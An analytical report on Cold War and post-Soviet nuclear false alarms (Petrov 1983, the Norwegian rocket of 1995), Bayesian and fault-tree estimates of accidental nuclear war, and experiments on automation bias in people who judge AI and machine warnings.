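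Another CIA study of the war scare argues that Soviet leaders were less interested in retaliating than in striking first. In that account, they wanted RYAN to warn them in time to attack the new Pershing II missile sites in West Germany, because those missiles could hit Soviet command bunkers in under ten minutes. If the study is right, Podvig's last step does not cover every case, since leaders who want to strike first will not wait for detonations. But a plan to attack the Pershings does not fit the night of the alarm very well, because the United States had not yet deployed them and the computer was reporting missiles already launched from Montana.

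It is harder to tell how firmly the procedure bound the leadership. In reply to a reader's question, Podvig wrote that there was no shortcut around the preliminary command and that the General Secretary could not order a launch alone. But he accepts that launch on warning was technically possible, so waiting for detonations seems to have been a rule that the leaders could physically have broken. The Federation of American Scientists describes even weaker control by political leaders in the Russian system that followed. It says the General Staff has direct access to the launch codes and can begin an attack without their permission.

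Some of Podvig's earlier work was less definite. In *Reducing the risk of an accidental launch* (2006), he wrote that both superpowers apparently believed either that the benefits of a launch-on-warning option outweighed the risks or that they could manage those risks. In the 2000 article, he, Forden and Postol wrote that it was unclear what arrangements for launch authority were in place on the night. He was firmer in his 2003 article, where he wrote that the Soviet military had never relied on the early-warning system. Podvig now says that nobody would have fired, but he also writes that "we simply don't know" what would have happened if Petrov had kept silent or confirmed the alarm.

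A Soviet launch that night would still have required a long series of mistakes. The General Staff would have had to accept five missiles as the start of a nuclear war. The top leaders would have had to agree on a conference call, issue the preliminary command, and then abandon the rule about waiting for explosions. All this would have had to happen in about half an hour, and for the last part of that time the radars would have shown no missiles. That seems unlikely, even with Andropov in charge. A preliminary command seems much more likely, and it could itself have been dangerous, because American intelligence might have noticed Soviet forces preparing to fire.

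### The logbook

The Soviet military first praised Petrov and then investigated him. According to Russia Matters, he recalled that Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces and later made the incident public, praised him. Investigators then pressed him about why he had not immediately written down what was happening. During the first alarm he had been holding a telephone in one hand and an intercom microphone in the other. The military reprimanded him for mistakes in the logbook, but Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77* notes that it did not punish him for failing to report the satellite's signal as an attack.

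The BBC article calls Petrov's decision a breach of instructions and a dereliction of duty. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert quoted in an NPR obituary carried by GBH, said that under all the protocols of his training Petrov should have reported the attack. But Forden and his co-authors describe the job of Petrov's centre as validating the satellites' warnings before forwarding them, so he must have been allowed to reject some of them. Petrov's reprimand was over paperwork, which would have been a strangely mild response if the investigators had thought he had disobeyed a clear order about nuclear attack.

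Petrov had another explanation for his treatment. He thought the investigators wanted to blame human error for the faults of a system that the military had rushed into service. He also said that if he had been rewarded, "someone would have had to take the rap" for the false alarm, probably including the influential scientists who had designed the system. The semi-official history does mention a "stern conversation" between the minister of defence and the chief designer.

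Both explanations could be true. The reprimand allowed the military to avoid saying whether an officer was free to reject a high-reliability warning. Asking for a written record was reasonable, because engineers needed one to find the fault. But the next duty officer to doubt the computer would have known that Petrov was reprimanded despite being right, so passing the alarm up would have looked safer.

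The records that could settle much of this are probably in Moscow. The duty logs of the General Staff and the Air Defence Forces should show when the alarm arrived, who rejected it, and whether Petrov's call came first. The investigation's report should quote his instructions. The launch regulations in force in September 1983 would show whether the leadership had to wait for detonations. If these documents survive, they are most likely in the archives of the Russian Defence Ministry and its General Staff, while papers from Andropov's office would probably be in the Presidential Archive. Outsiders have some Soviet documents on nuclear policy in the Kataev archive, and Podvig recalls nothing in it that contradicts Khromov. The Moscow records might show whether anyone told Andropov about this alarm, but not how he would have reacted to a confirmed one.

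## The Norwegian rocket, 1995: whether the alarm reached Yeltsin

A real rocket caused the 1995 alarm, unlike the one in 1983, when a Soviet satellite registered sunlight as missiles. On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a Black Brant XII, and officers had to work out what it was. Norwegian and American scientists had launched the four-stage research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It flew north, away from Russia, and came down near Spitsbergen in the Arctic. The next day, President Boris Yeltsin told journalists that the rocket had led him to use his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Whether he did so is still disputed.

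### Why it looked like a Trident

Forden and colleagues compared the rocket's flight with that of a Trident, the ballistic missile carried by American submarines. The Black Brant's first two stages fell away too low for the Russian radars to detect. The third stage burned out below the radar horizon but coasted up into view behind the rest of the rocket, much as a Trident's discarded first stage would. The fourth stage then rose like a Trident on its second motor, and the rocket shed its nosecone at a similar height and speed. Forden and colleagues think it nearly certain that the radar computers were set to raise an alarm at these signs.

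The rocket crossed the path that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow. Although a single missile flying away from Russia would be a strange way to begin a war, a Trident on that course could have set off nuclear explosions at high altitude to blind the Russian radars, so that they could not measure the main attack behind it. A missile from that area could also have reached Russia's nuclear-armed submarines on the Kola Peninsula, much closer than Moscow, in five or six minutes.

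### The failed notification

Norway's Foreign Ministry had announced the launch in a letter dated 21 December 1994 to foreign embassies in Oslo. The letter gave the launch site, the areas where the stages would fall, and a launch period from 15 January to 10 February. The journalist Andrew Higgins reported in *How Boris saved the Kremlin* that Norway also put a warning on the international aviation network and, on the day of the launch, gave the time and place to ships and regional air traffic controllers. A Russian scientist was visiting the rocket range that morning.

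The radar crews apparently knew none of this. *'Missile Attack' on Russia Was Just a Science Probe* (Los Angeles Times, 1995) reports that Russian officials later confirmed Norway had given notice. The information therefore probably got lost inside the Russian government, though nobody has publicly established where.

The letter might not have prevented the alarm even if the crews had seen it. The launch period lasted almost four weeks because the scientists were waiting for the right conditions, so the crews could not have known from the letter whether to expect a launch on a particular morning. Norway had launched more than 600 research rockets from Andøya, and this was the largest so far. The letter named the model and mentioned its four stages, but did not say it was bigger than the earlier rockets. Chatham House adds that the launch was not covered by a 1988 agreement under which Washington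 and Moscow notified each other of ballistic missile launches.

### Twenty-four minutes

The rocket took off at 9.24 a.m. Moscow time, its last motor burned out 93 seconds later, and it landed at 9.48. Since a coasting rocket takes about as long to fall as to rise, it must have reached its highest point, about 1,450 kilometres up, at around 9.36.

Forden and his co-authors cite reports that Russian leaders tracked the rocket for roughly ten minutes, until it was near that point, before ending the alert. In other accounts, the military recognised much sooner that the rocket was harmless. That afternoon, an air defence source told the Russian news agency Interfax that officers knew it would land outside Russia as soon as they saw its trajectory. Eugene Habiger, a general who commanded US strategic nuclear forces later in the 1990s, gave a similar account in *How close did we come?*, a set of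 interviews for the American documentary series *Frontline*. He said that within "tens of seconds" of starting the procedure for contacting the president, the Russians had established that there was no threat.

These accounts may be compatible. Officers could have seen quickly that the rocket would not land in Russia and still kept watching in case it exploded high above the Arctic.

Russia's satellites detected no launches from the American missile fields. This made a blinding attack less plausible, because no land-based missiles were following the rocket. But the satellites could not detect missiles launched from the ocean, so they could not rule out that the rocket was a Trident or that there were others.

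### Did the alert reach the briefcase?

Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age" because, he said, no leader of a nuclear power had ever before opened a nuclear briefcase in response to what seemed a real threat. David Hoffman, who also interviewed Petrov, gave a detailed account in the Washington Post in March 1998. US senator Pat Roberts entered the article in the Congressional Record (Roberts 1998, *NATO Expansion*).

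According to Hoffman's article, the radar operators knew they could be reprimanded for a false alarm, but they also remembered Mathias Rust, a German teenager who flew a small plane through Soviet air defences in 1987 and landed in Red Square. They reported an unidentified missile with an unknown destination. The general on duty also decided it was better to pass the alert on than to take the blame for a disaster. The alert then went to three briefcases, held by Yeltsin, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, who talked by telephone while following the flight on their terminals. A briefcase can transmit only permission to fire, and the General Staff controls the launch itself.

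Much of this comes from Nikolai Devyanin, the briefcase's chief designer. Quotations in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018) show that Pry also used him as a source, so the two main alarming accounts are not independent.

Podvig is the strongest sceptic. In Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020), which collects Russian and Western accounts, he says that the alarm probably reached the command centre of the early-warning army but is "highly unlikely" to have reached Yeltsin. He finds it "quite plausible" that officials staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin the next day.

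| Source | Position | How far the alarm went |
|---|---|---|
| Boris Yeltsin | President of Russia | He used the briefcase and followed the whole flight |
| Nikolai Devyanin | Chief designer of the briefcase | To all three briefcases |
| Vladimir Dvorkin | Head of a Russian military research institute | To the president, but with no move towards retaliation |
| Eugene Habiger | US general | The Russians contacted the president, but alerted no forces |
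| Officers quoted in Izvestia, 1997 | Early-warning station | They quickly saw that the rocket was harmless |
| Pavel Podvig | Independent analyst | Probably no higher than the early-warning army |

Yeltsin knew whether he had used the briefcase, but he had reasons to say that he had. He exaggerated at least a little when he said he had tracked the rocket "from beginning to end", since nobody could have alerted him until the radars had detected it. Devyanin knew how an alert would travel through the equipment he had designed, but he may have learned what happened that morning from others. The officers in Izvestia could judge what the radar showed, but they may not have known what the General Staff did with their report.

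Dvorkin thought the danger was imaginary, but he told Frontline that the information had gone to the president. His testimony is useful because this admission did not help his argument. But he also said that nobody had investigated the incident, so he may have been relying on Yeltsin's public statement. Habiger's account was also second-hand, and he called it the best explanation he had.

Podvig bases his conclusion on how the warning system works and on conversations with people who knew it, but his view has changed. In 2000 he and his co-authors wrote that Yeltsin was directly involved in assessing the alarm. In *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* (2004), Podvig wrote that the alarm seemed to have gone all the way up by the time the military identified the rocket. According to an abstract of his 2005 article on the website of Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, the military had already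 identified the rocket when the alarm reached Yeltsin. Chatham House has also become less certain. Its *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (2016) states that Yeltsin learned of the launch within minutes, but its later study calls it "not at all clear" when he became involved.

The alert probably reached the briefcases, perhaps after officers had decided that the rocket was harmless. The evidence for this is weak because the sources may all depend on Yeltsin, Devyanin or the Russian military. There is even less evidence that Yeltsin had to decide whether to retaliate.

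### Reasons to exaggerate

Yeltsin made his announcement while the Russian army was struggling in Chechnya. On a visit to the city of Lipetsk the day after the launch, he complained that the media kept calling the army weak. He boasted that the army had known the rocket's origin, speed, trajectory and landing point within a minute. Mikhail Kolesnikov, the chief of the General Staff, said three stations had tracked the rocket and that he hoped foreign observers who had dismissed the army because of Chechnya would take note. The newspaper Kommersant suggested that Yeltsin had mentioned the briefcase deliberately to remind the West of Russia's strength.

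If the boast is true and the military knew within a minute where the rocket would land, it also knew that the rocket would not hit Russia, which is hard to reconcile with the claim of an emergency.

Officers in the warning system may have had their own reasons to publicise the alarm. Izvestia's sources said that the officers then faced a proposal to put them under the Strategic Missile Forces, and that the incident let them show Yeltsin how important they were and delay the change. The Missile Forces took over parts of the system a few years later.

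These motives make a staged scene believable, but they do not show that anyone staged it. A president who wanted to look strong would have had just as much reason to publicise a real alert. Officials who played the incident down also wanted to show that Russia's nuclear forces were under control.

### Would Russia have fired at one missile?

Dvorkin argued that no president would launch on warning because of one missile, or even two or three. Podvig agrees and adds that the standard procedure was to wait for nuclear detonations on Russian territory. In his 2004 memo, he thought launch on warning was likely only if the military had other evidence of an attack, such as a serious crisis. In January 1995, relations with Washington were fairly good.

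Bruce Blair disagreed. He told Frontline there was "definitely a risk" of a mistaken launch. He could not say how large the risk was, but said it could have been very high in a different context.

The small number of missiles was less reassuring than it had been in 1983, because a blinding attack might need only one. Even so, the sensible response to a suspected blinding attack would be to look for the main attack, and the satellites showed nothing coming from the American missile fields. The situation could have become much worse if a radar station had lost power while the rocket was overhead, because the failure might have looked like the blinding explosion. Such a power loss was plausible in Russia at the time. The Los Angeles Times reported that in 1994 the Moscow power company had cut off electricity to the Strategic Rocket Forces' headquarters for at least 74 minutes over an unpaid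 bill, though emergency power kept the command bunker running.

### What later versions added

In February 1998 the CBS programme 60 Minutes reported that Yeltsin and his aides had been "barely two minutes from ordering a retaliatory strike", according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Near nuclear strike on US revealed* (1998). The figure may come from subtracting two times in Frontline's *A close call*, which gives the Russians ten minutes to detect an attack, assess it and decide, and says the objects fell into the sea eight minutes after the alarm. That would leave two minutes to make a decision, which is different from being two minutes away from a launch. The eight minutes are also doubtful, because in a 24-minute flight the alarm would have had to sound about 16 minutes after take-off, when the rocket was already falling. Dvorkin said the two-minute story belonged in "the land of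 fantasy".

According to Frontline, submarine commanders were also ordered to prepare for combat, and Russian commanders then waited four minutes for a launch order. Blair told Hoffman that the strategic forces had received a signal to increase their readiness, but Habiger said that no force had changed its status. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote in 1997 that the alert had reportedly not reached the crews at missile bases. James Woolsey, who had stepped down as CIA director shortly before the launch, told Congress in 1996 that the Russians had gone on "some sort of" alert, which he described as a greater degree of "strategic inquisitiveness".

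The arms control advocate Joseph Cirincione went further in a 2013 book, writing that "we believe" senior officers advised Yeltsin that he had to launch. Hoffman had found that little was known even about what Yeltsin said. Wright's *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995* (2015) states that the experiment led Russia to prepare a nuclear attack on the United States. Interfax reported the incident the same afternoon, wrongly saying that Russia had shot the rocket down, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022) claims that Russian news did not cover it for a week.

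NTI's *Russian President alerted of a nuclear missile heading toward Russian soil* states that Yeltsin "defied protocol" because he did not believe the United States would attack. It also dates the launch to June. The earlier accounts contain no evidence that any protocol required Yeltsin to fire. Devyanin said that the duty officers had followed their instructions, and Habiger described a general working through a checklist. The NTI page presents Yeltsin as overriding the alarm, as Petrov did, but the people known to have had a choice in 1995 were the radar operators and the duty general, who by Devyanin's account chose to pass the alarm up.

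### A real rocket with the wrong meaning

In *Reducing the risk of an accidental launch*, Podvig distinguishes false data from true data that people misinterpret. He argues that both kinds of error are especially hard to catch, because the warning and command systems behave just as they would in a real attack. But the two errors call for different checks. In June 1980, officers could tell that the missiles were false by looking at the sensors. In 1995 a better radar, or a satellite able to see the launch, would have confirmed that there was a rocket but not what it was for.

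The crews needed to know about the Norwegian experiment, and a later launch suggests how much that could help. In January 1999 Norway notified Russia of another research rocket. The Russian missile forces detected it and announced that it posed no threat, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Norwegian Missile Launch a “Routine” Event This Time*. The crews had also learned from 1995 what such a rocket could look like, so the notice may not fully explain the response.

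Without that information, the crews needed time to work out where the rocket would land. Each radar measurement after the last motor burned out improved their estimate. But a Trident fired from the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow less than ten minutes after the radars first detected it. The Russians took about ten minutes to end the alert, according to the account cited by Forden and his co-authors, or around half an hour, according to a Russian newspaper quoted by Russia Matters.

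## How much a human check is worth

In each of these alarms, somebody had to judge whether a warning was true. The value of that judgment depends on how likely such a warning is to be true, and on how much worse launching by mistake would be than waiting during a real attack. American records from around 1980 allow a rough calculation.

### Four serious warnings in eighteen months

According to Hart and Goldwater, the American command posts held 3,703 routine missile display conferences between January 1979 and June 1980. Each followed a real detection by a sensor or a change in how operators had set up the sensors. Another 147 conferences dealt with possible threats to North America. Four events led to a threat assessment conference, two involving false computer data and two involving real but harmless objects.

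The count misses some faults. Spokesmen for NORAD told the senators that its equipment might send out false information two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of these incidents before June 1980.

The period was unusually bad. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis by a US Navy lieutenant, gives NORAD's figures for seven years.

| | 1977 | 1978 | 1979 | 1980 | 1981 | 1982 | 1983 |
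|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences on possible threats | 43 | 70 | 78 | 149 | 186 | 218 | 255 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Marsh attributes the growing number of possible threats to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling conferences. The zeros recorded for threat assessment conferences after 1980 may partly reflect a stricter procedure. By 1985, if the sensor site did not confirm a warning, NORAD's commander would probably look for a fault before calling one.

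### From a warning to a probability

Let *a* be the expected number of real attacks per year and *f* the number of serious false warnings per year. If every real attack would produce a serious warning, then by Bayes' rule the probability that a given serious warning is real is *a*/(*a* + *f*).

Four serious warnings in 18 months is about 2.7 a year. Nobody knows the yearly chance of an attack, but if we assume it is 1 in 1,000, about one serious warning in 2,700 would be real, and an officer who dismissed every such warning without looking at it would almost always be right.

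If a second, independent sensor detects 99 per cent of real attacks and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of false warnings, the probability of an attack after it confirms a warning is 0.99*a*/(0.99*a* + 0.01*f*), or about 1 in 28. The warning is still probably false, because real attacks are so rare. But if a crisis raises the chance of an attack to 10 per cent a year, the probability after the same confirmation is about 79 per cent.

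| Evidence | Calm: attack chance 1 in 1,000 a year | Crisis: attack chance 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| One serious warning | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 28 |
| Warning confirmed by a second sensor | 1 in 28 | 79% |

The sensors are equally good in both columns. Only the political situation has changed.

A real crisis could shift the odds further by concentrating the risk in a short time. If the 10 per cent chance applied to a crisis of 13 days, the usual length given for the Cuban missile crisis, a single unconfirmed warning would be real about half the time. Leaders sometimes receive alarming estimates. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites the journalist Bob Woodward's account that in autumn 2022 American intelligence estimated a 50 per cent chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson. That estimate was for the war in Ukraine, not for an attack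 on the United States.

When false alarms are rarer, people have more reason to believe any warning, including a false one. On Marsh's figures, there were six threat assessment conferences in seven years. At that lower rate, a confirmed warning would be true about 10 per cent of the time in calm conditions and 92 per cent of the time in the crisis.

These probabilities are imprecise, and *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* cautions that they may be "fuzzy" when there is little evidence behind them. But the calculation exposes a flaw in how NORAD reportedly weighed evidence. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, quote Blair as writing that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two of them justified a high-confidence assessment. In a crisis, political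 tension could therefore count as one confirmation and a single false alarm as the other. In the table, that combination gives odds of only 1 in 28.

### When one fault misleads both sensors

The second sensor adds this much only if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Marsh compared a policy of launching on a warning from one kind of sensor with one of launching only when both kinds agree. She called the second policy "launch under attack", but neither policy requires a detonation before launch.

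Marsh assumed one false alarm a year. If the president acted on every alarm, the one-sensor policy would lead to an accidental war after about a year on average. Under the two-sensor policy, an accidental war would require a second false alarm to begin within 27 minutes of the first, because a land-based missile flies for about 30 minutes and launching in response takes at least three. The chance of that is 27 minutes divided by the number of minutes in a year, or 0.000051, so the average wait would be at least 19,467 years.

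This figure holds only if the alarms are independent. If one false alarm in a hundred came from a fault that set off both kinds of sensor, a double alarm would occur about once a century.

A common-mode failure has a similar effect on the Bayesian calculation. If one false warning in ten has a cause that also makes the second sensor confirm it, the rate of false confirmation rises from 1 per cent to about 11 per cent. In the crisis, the probability of an attack after a confirmed warning falls from 79 to about 25 per cent. If every false warning had such a cause, confirmation would add nothing. Officers who did not know about the shared fault would still think an attack was likely. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) raises the possibility of an adversary tampering with warning systems through a cyberattack, which could deliberately create a shared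 fault.

A crisis can also link errors that would be independent in calm times. Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, thought simultaneous false alerts from both kinds of sensor very unlikely under normal circumstances, but he warned that officers would be less ready to blame a computer in a crisis.

Borning recounts an example from 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. American headquarters in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down over Syria, and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. The jets were a flock of swans, the fighters were part of an escort for Syria's president, the bomber had mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. The reports seemed to confirm one another, but the crisis made each easier to misread as hostile.

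According to Blair, NORAD took the threat of sabotage and jamming seriously enough to treat an unexplained sensor failure during a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack. An ordinary breakdown could therefore appear to confirm a false alarm.

A person who only rereads the same display will repeat its errors. Human judgment adds most when it draws on other sources, such as a telephone call to the radar site or the knowledge that Khrushchev was in New York.

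### When launching is better than waiting

Let *F* be the extra harm from launching when there is no attack, *M* the extra harm from waiting when the attack is real, and *p* the probability of an attack. Launching does less expected harm than waiting when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently, when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold for launching is 50 per cent. It rises to 91 per cent if a mistaken launch is ten times as bad as waiting, and to 99 per cent if it is a hundred times as bad. The crisis figure of 79 per cent would justify launching only if a mistaken launch were less than about 3.7 times as bad as waiting.

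*M* is easy to overstate because launching would not save the people whom the incoming missiles are about to kill. *M* covers only the harm that a prompt launch would prevent, such as the loss of the silo missiles, the possible loss of any ability to retaliate, and further strikes by enemy forces that those missiles could have destroyed. A country with submarines safe at sea loses less by waiting, so its threshold is higher. *F* includes all the harm of a nuclear war that would not otherwise have happened.

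Defenders of prompt launch would reply that a country known to wait may invite an attack. That is a reason to adopt a prompt-launch policy in advance, because the policy could reduce *a*, but it doesn't make a particular warning more likely to be true.

Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, modelled this choice for four American policies, from launch after impact to launch on warning. For each, they calculated the chances of an accidental strike and of being unable to respond. Marsh argued that reducing one kind of error necessarily raises the other. That is true if the evidence stays the same, but a person who finds new evidence can reduce both.

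The value of a human check also depends on the time available for it. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), which applies Bayesian methods to the days before Pearl Harbor, treats the time needed for a response as part of the warning decision. If a leader can still launch safely at 12.20, launching at 12.10 gives up ten minutes in which someone might discover that the alarm is false.

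These numbers can also be used to estimate the value of a human check compared with a rule of launching on every confirmed warning. In calm conditions, false warnings would pass both sensors about once every 37 years, so the rule would start accidental wars far more often than once in 500 years, the limit in the earlier example of automatic retaliation. Even a person who decided by tossing a coin would do better than the rule, because almost all the launches the coin prevented would be mistakes. The rule would be better only if waiting were more than about 27 times as bad as a mistaken launch.

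In the crisis, real attacks would account for nearly four out of five confirmed warnings. A person checking those warnings would therefore need to do better than a coin toss, unless a mistaken launch were much worse than waiting during a real attack. Someone who rejected 90 per cent of the false warnings and 5 per cent of the real ones would be worth having unless waiting were almost five times as bad as a mistaken launch.

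### What a clean record proves

Nobody launched in response to any of the four serious warnings. If a human check fails with probability *q*, the chance of four successes in a row is (1 − *q*)⁴, which is below 5 per cent only if *q* is above about 53 per cent. Four correct judgments therefore rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a check that fails more than about half the time. The count of four may itself be too high, because in June 1980 the command posts had already rejected the data when the conference met.

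Using all 147 possible threats gives a much lower upper limit on the failure rate, about 2 per cent. But most of those cases were easy, so they show little about how people would handle a difficult one. With almost a hundred such conferences a year, a 2 per cent failure rate would also mean about two failures a year.

At 2.7 serious warnings a year, it would take about 8,000 correct judgments, or 3,000 years of records, to show with the same confidence that people would wrongly accept a serious warning less than once in a thousand years.

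The record also covers only one of the two possible errors, accepting a false warning. An officer who rejected every warning without looking at it would have had a perfect record too. Neither country has come under nuclear attack, so nobody knows how often people would dismiss a true warning.

Survivorship may also skew the record of human checks, because if a check had failed badly enough, few people would be left to count the failure. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that observed frequencies systematically understate the risk of catastrophes that destroy their observers. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) denies that the loss of observers creates a bias like ordinary survivorship bias.

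The dispute affects how much weight the clean record deserves. Four successes are about 15 times as likely with a check that fails 1 per cent of the time as with one that fails half the time, so the record favours the better check by that ratio if survival counts as ordinary evidence. The strongest version of the survivorship argument would give the record no weight if nobody could have observed a failure. A nuclear war would probably leave many survivors who knew about it, so the record is some evidence, though the small number of difficult cases is a bigger problem than survivorship.

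Secrecy also limits the record. According to Barrett and colleagues, NORAD has not released its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s, so the lack of publicly known American false alarms since then does not show that there were none.

### Models of accidental nuclear war

With so few cases to count, analysts estimate the risk of war from the steps that could lead to it. Hellman explains in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that engineers use this method in nuclear power and spaceflight to estimate the risk of catastrophes that have not yet happened.

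Wallace, Crissey and Sennott concluded in *Accidental Nuclear War* (1986) that, under launch on warning, a lengthy crisis would have about a 50 per cent chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger a strategic attack. This is the chance of an alarm that nobody resolves in time, but a leader might still refuse to launch. The estimate also doesn't account for how often crises happen. Marsh had criticised earlier work by Crissey and Sennott for counting every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm, and for assuming that retaliation was automatic once time ran out.

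Barrett and colleagues tried to fill those gaps with a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must combine to produce a failure. In calm conditions, a false alarm leads to accidental war only if it is serious, reaches the level that includes the president, and results in a decision to launch. In a crisis, a lesser alarm can also start the sequence if nobody resolves it in time. The researchers also included the possibility that a leader would mistake a terrorist nuclear attack for a strike by the other country.

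The time available has a large effect in this model. If officers take *y* minutes on average to resolve an alarm, and resolution times follow an exponential distribution, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved after *w* minutes is *e* to the power −*w*/*y*. The appendix by Barrett and colleagues gives 3.5 minutes as the most likely average. By its figures, American leaders in a crisis would have about 20 minutes to decide how to respond to an apparent attack by land-based missiles, and just over three minutes if the missiles came from submarines. With those values, about 0.3 per cent of alarms would still be unresolved when the time ran out for a land-based attack, compared with about 40 per cent for a submarine attack.

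Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times with different inputs. The average chance of an accidental war was 2 per cent a year and the median 0.9 per cent, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 7 per cent. If leaders would believe an alarm only during a crisis, the average fell to 1 per cent and the median to 0.3 per cent, with a range from 0.001 to 5 per cent.

The model's weakest inputs are its estimates of human judgment. For a crisis, Barrett and colleagues treat every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely for a leader launching in response to a false alarm that reaches them, so the average is one half. For calm conditions the average is one third, because they count the Norwegian rocket as one case in which a leader considered launching and decided against it. The evidence that Yeltsin faced that decision is weak, and without his case the average would rise to one half.

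The model also assumes that Russian procedures work much like American ones. If Russian leaders would wait for detonations before launching, as Podvig says Soviet leaders would have, much of the estimated risk from the Russian side disappears.

The historical record cannot narrow the range much. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without an accidental war ruled out, with 95 per cent confidence, an average risk above 8 per cent a year. Extending the count from 2012 to 2026 lowers that limit to about 6 per cent, which is still far above most of their estimates.

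Other estimates cover nuclear war from all causes. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds*, put the expected probability over 66 years at more than 50 per cent, or just over 1 per cent a year. Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compared the risk before the Ukraine war to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk during the war to playing once a year. With a six-chamber revolver, these are annual risks of about 1 per cent and 17 per cent.

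Several estimates fall near 1 per cent, but they are not independent. Barrett and colleagues took their crisis frequency from Hellman's earlier work, and all these analysts draw on the same short history. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett later set out 14 scenarios and 60 historical incidents in *A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War* (2018), but gave no overall probability because experts disagree about how close the incidents came to war. Brookings' *How Not to Estimate the Likelihood of Nuclear War* argues that there is no way to decide between subjective estimates.

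Barrett and colleagues advise giving more weight to ranges and trends than to particular values. On their assumptions, crises would occupy less than 0.2 per cent of the time but account for about half of the estimated risk.

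## Whether people question a machine under time pressure

A human check helps only if the person weighs the warning instead of passing on whatever the machine reports. Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should raise doubt, gives some reason to worry that people won't do this. They may follow a machine's wrong advice, or fail to act because it has raised no alarm. They may also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's good advice in favour of their own judgment.

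### Experiments with pilots, the public and cadets

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the idea of automation bias in the 1990s, and much of the early research concerned aviation. In an experiment they published with Mark Burdick in 1999, people performed a simulated flight task with a reliable but imperfect automated aid. Participants missed events that the aid failed to flag, and followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments showed it was wrong. People without the aid monitored better.

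In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries ten or seven seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants then usually received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background, and 16 per cent for those with the most. A moderate background in AI seems to have made people more willing to defer to it. But switching was not always a mistake, because the advice was often right.

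Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguished switches to a right answer from switches to a wrong one. They gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, the same task as in the earlier experiment and compared them with 702 of its participants who were of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. Those percentages are of all the easier rounds, including those where the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice alone, the adjusted estimates are about 8 and 18 per cent.

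The cadets' training may explain the difference, but they were also better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. The public got 52 per cent right, which is hardly better than guessing between two answers. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

Kahn and her co-authors also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which they interpret as algorithm aversion. That figure is probably too high, since the analysis seems to include cadets who kept their answer because the AI already agreed with it. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in 44 per cent of them, or about 519 rounds in total, and the analysis covers nearly all of these (516).

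More encouragingly, the cadets' doubt was selective. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told the adviser was thoroughly tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still in testing. The public switched about equally often in both cases.

These experiments may underestimate automation bias in a warning centre. Participants identified the aircraft themselves before they saw any advice, whereas a duty officer usually starts from the machine's report. The advice was also wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people show more automation bias when an aid is consistently accurate, as a warning system might seem to be after months without a serious false alarm.

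The effect of time pressure is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, notes that some experiments have found that people rely more on automation when short of time, while others have found that they rely on it less.

### Three false threats that people confirmed

Air-defence crews have made similar decisions with real missiles. The times for the first two cases below come from Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents. The third case comes from the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), a forensic report that draws partly on classified intelligence.

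| Incident | What the equipment showed | What people added | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS *Vincennes* and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 | An unidentified aircraft, climbing | Reports that it was descending and sending a military signal | About four minutes from radar contact to the decision to fire |
| Patriot battery and British Tornado, 2003 | A missile of the kind that homes in on radars | Acceptance of that label | About one minute |
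| Iranian missile unit and Flight 752, 2020 | An aircraft, probably on a false bearing | A judgment that it was a cruise missile | 43 seconds from that judgment to the first shot |

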